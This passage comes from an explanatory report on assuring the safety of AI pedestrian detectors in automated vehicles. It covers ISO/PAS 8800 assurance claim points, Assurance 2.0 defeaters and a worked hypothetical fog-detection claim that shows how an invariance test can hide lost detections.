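A new standard may narrow this gap. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) describes an international project with joint leaders from China and the US that aims to turn general principles into measurable limits. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, cites a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would have to divide this rate among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

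The zero-event rule requires about 30,000 hours without an incident to show that rate for the whole vehicle at 95 per cent confidence. If the developers allot 1 per cent of the permitted incidents to missed pedestrians in fog, and fog makes up 0.5 per cent of driving time, the limit for those incidents is one per 5,000 hours of fog. Showing that would take about 15,000 hours of fog driving without one. A numerical limit makes assessments easier to compare, but the safety argument still needs other evidence.

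### Assurance claim points and defeaters

An assurance argument can look complete and still contain a weak step. Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a way to examine single steps, called assurance claim points. These mark places in the argument where the developer has to give separate reasons for confidence. The headings in ISO's August 2024 draft show three kinds of place:

- an assumption or piece of context, such as the claim that the test fog is realistic
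- an inference, such as the step from "the output did not change" to "the detector is safe in fog"
- a piece of evidence, such as the test report itself.

The fog examples are illustrations and do not come from the annex, which is informative. Developers can therefore use a different method.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, records doubts as part of the argument and calls them defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The goal is that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This is ambitious for a network in an open environment, since one new recording can reveal an unknown triggering condition.

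A developer who records only doubts that are easy to answer will produce a tidy but misleading argument. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, list this confirmation bias among the method's unsolved problems. They propose searching for doubts systematically under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For a fog test, "people" might lead to a doubt about labelling errors, and "measurement" to a doubt about the tolerance. The search makes omissions less likely, but no one can show that a list of doubts is complete, and the same is true of a list of triggering conditions.

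Some published arguments record many doubts. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted between 45 and 153 defeaters in each of six assurance cases, with an average of 99. Five of the cases also listed between 7 and 37 residual doubts each. A case with 37 residual doubts is not necessarily weaker than one with 7, because its developers may have been more candid.

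This work takes time, and practitioners name the extra effort as a barrier to using methods for assessing confidence. Diemert and Weber estimate that three methods for calculating a level of confidence would take between 13 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements. The estimate assumes an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which may be enough to check whether someone signed a document but not to judge whether a fog formula suits a particular lens.

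### A fog claim under examination

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer claims that a detector finds at least 90 per cent of pedestrians up to 40 metres away in daytime fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. The evidence is an invariance test in which the developer added fog to 2,000 road images. In 97 per cent of them, the detector gave the same answer as it had for the original image about whether there was a pedestrian within 40 metres.

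An assessor could raise at least six doubts:

| Doubt | Part of the argument | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector may miss the same pedestrians with and without fog, or lose many of them in fog | Inference | Correct answers for the test images |
| The added fog may be easier than real fog | Assumption | Recordings in real fog of measured visibility |
| The developer may have trained the network with the same fog formula | Evidence | Training records and a test with real fog |
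| Many images may show the same few people | Evidence | Number of independent scenes, sorted by clothing, distance and light |
| The network in the car may differ from the one in the test | Evidence | Version records and a repeat of the test on the car's computer |
| Fog may coincide with a dirty windscreen | Context | Tests of both together, or a reason to accept the remaining risk |

The first doubt is more serious than the 97 per cent figure makes it seem. The detector's answer changed in 60 of the 2,000 images. Suppose the developer labels the images and finds that only 400 show a pedestrian within 40 metres, never more than one per image. Without fog, the detector found 384 of them, or 96 per cent. If all 60 changes were pedestrians lost in fog, it would find only 324, or 81 per cent, and the claim would be false. The 1,600 images without a pedestrian would have hidden this loss by raising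 the share of unchanged answers.

Comparing the detections with the labels settles the matter. Suppose only 12 of the changes were lost pedestrians and the other 48 were in false detections. The detector then found 372 of the 400 pedestrians in fog, or 93 per cent, and the developer has answered the doubt for the added fog. The assessor might still ask about the other 48 changes, because false detections can lead to needless braking.

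To settle the second doubt, the developer records 200 pedestrians in separate scenes in real fog with a measured visibility of 100 metres. The detector finds 170 of them, or 85 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate lies between about 79 and 89 per cent, so the claim fails despite the good result with added fog. A retrained network might meet the claim, but the developer could also restrict it to thinner fog. If the detector finds 190 of another 200 pedestrians at a visibility of 200 metres, the true rate is between about 91 and 97 per cent, which supports the narrower claim.

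The narrower claim raises a new doubt about whether the car can detect that visibility has fallen below 200 metres. If its estimate can be up to 50 metres too high, the car has to slow down or hand over as soon as the estimate falls below 250 metres. This part of the argument requires tests of the degradation detection.

The fifth doubt is whether the network still detects faint outlines after engineers simplify it. They often do this after training so that the network runs fast enough on the car's computer. Annex G of the ISO draft has a section on demonstrating safety in the "target execution environment", meaning the hardware and software on which the network will run. Running the same 2,000 images through the original and simplified versions would show how often their outputs differ.

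The last doubt may have to remain unresolved, because recordings rarely capture real fog, a dirty windscreen and a pedestrian together. The developer can document it as a residual risk, with an estimate of how often this combination occurs and a plan to look for such cases once customers are driving the car.

A recent ISO standard may help with doubts about artificial fog. It gives developers, test organisations and regulators a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy, according to *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026). Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, one of Chen's co-authors, jointly led the work. A common procedure would make fog models easier to compare.

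### Published opinions on invariance tests

Public verdicts on invariance testing appear to be rare. The announcements by SGS and TÜV Rheinland do not mention it, and neither does Gasgoo's article on Mobileye. None of them gives an example of evidence that the auditors accepted or rejected.

Published opinions from assessors and safety consultants are more general. Irene Chuang, a manager at TÜV Rheinland Taiwan, told an industry forum that traditional testing rules are no longer enough now that AI is moving into steering and braking (Shu, 2026, *Rethinking road safety*). Joyce and colleagues at the consultancy Critical Systems Labs argue that confidence in machine learning depends heavily on whether the testing is adequate, because no one writes detailed requirements for what the network learns. They build an argument by repeatedly asking what doubts remain and what evidence addresses them.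 Both opinions imply that an assessor should ask why a test is adequate before looking at the score, though neither is about invariance tests in particular.

Hawkins's stop-sign argument, which includes a search for the haze level that causes failure, comes closest to a published example. But it is a teaching document, and no assessor had to accept or reject it.

An assessor's decision in a real project therefore has to be inferred. An assessor who followed the fog example would probably accept the invariance test as a way to find changed answers in a large set of images, but reject it as the only evidence for a detection rate. The decision would be easier for a narrower claim, for instance that a software update has not made the detector more sensitive to light haze. That claim is about the change in output itself, and the main doubts are whether the haze is realistic and the images are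 well chosen.
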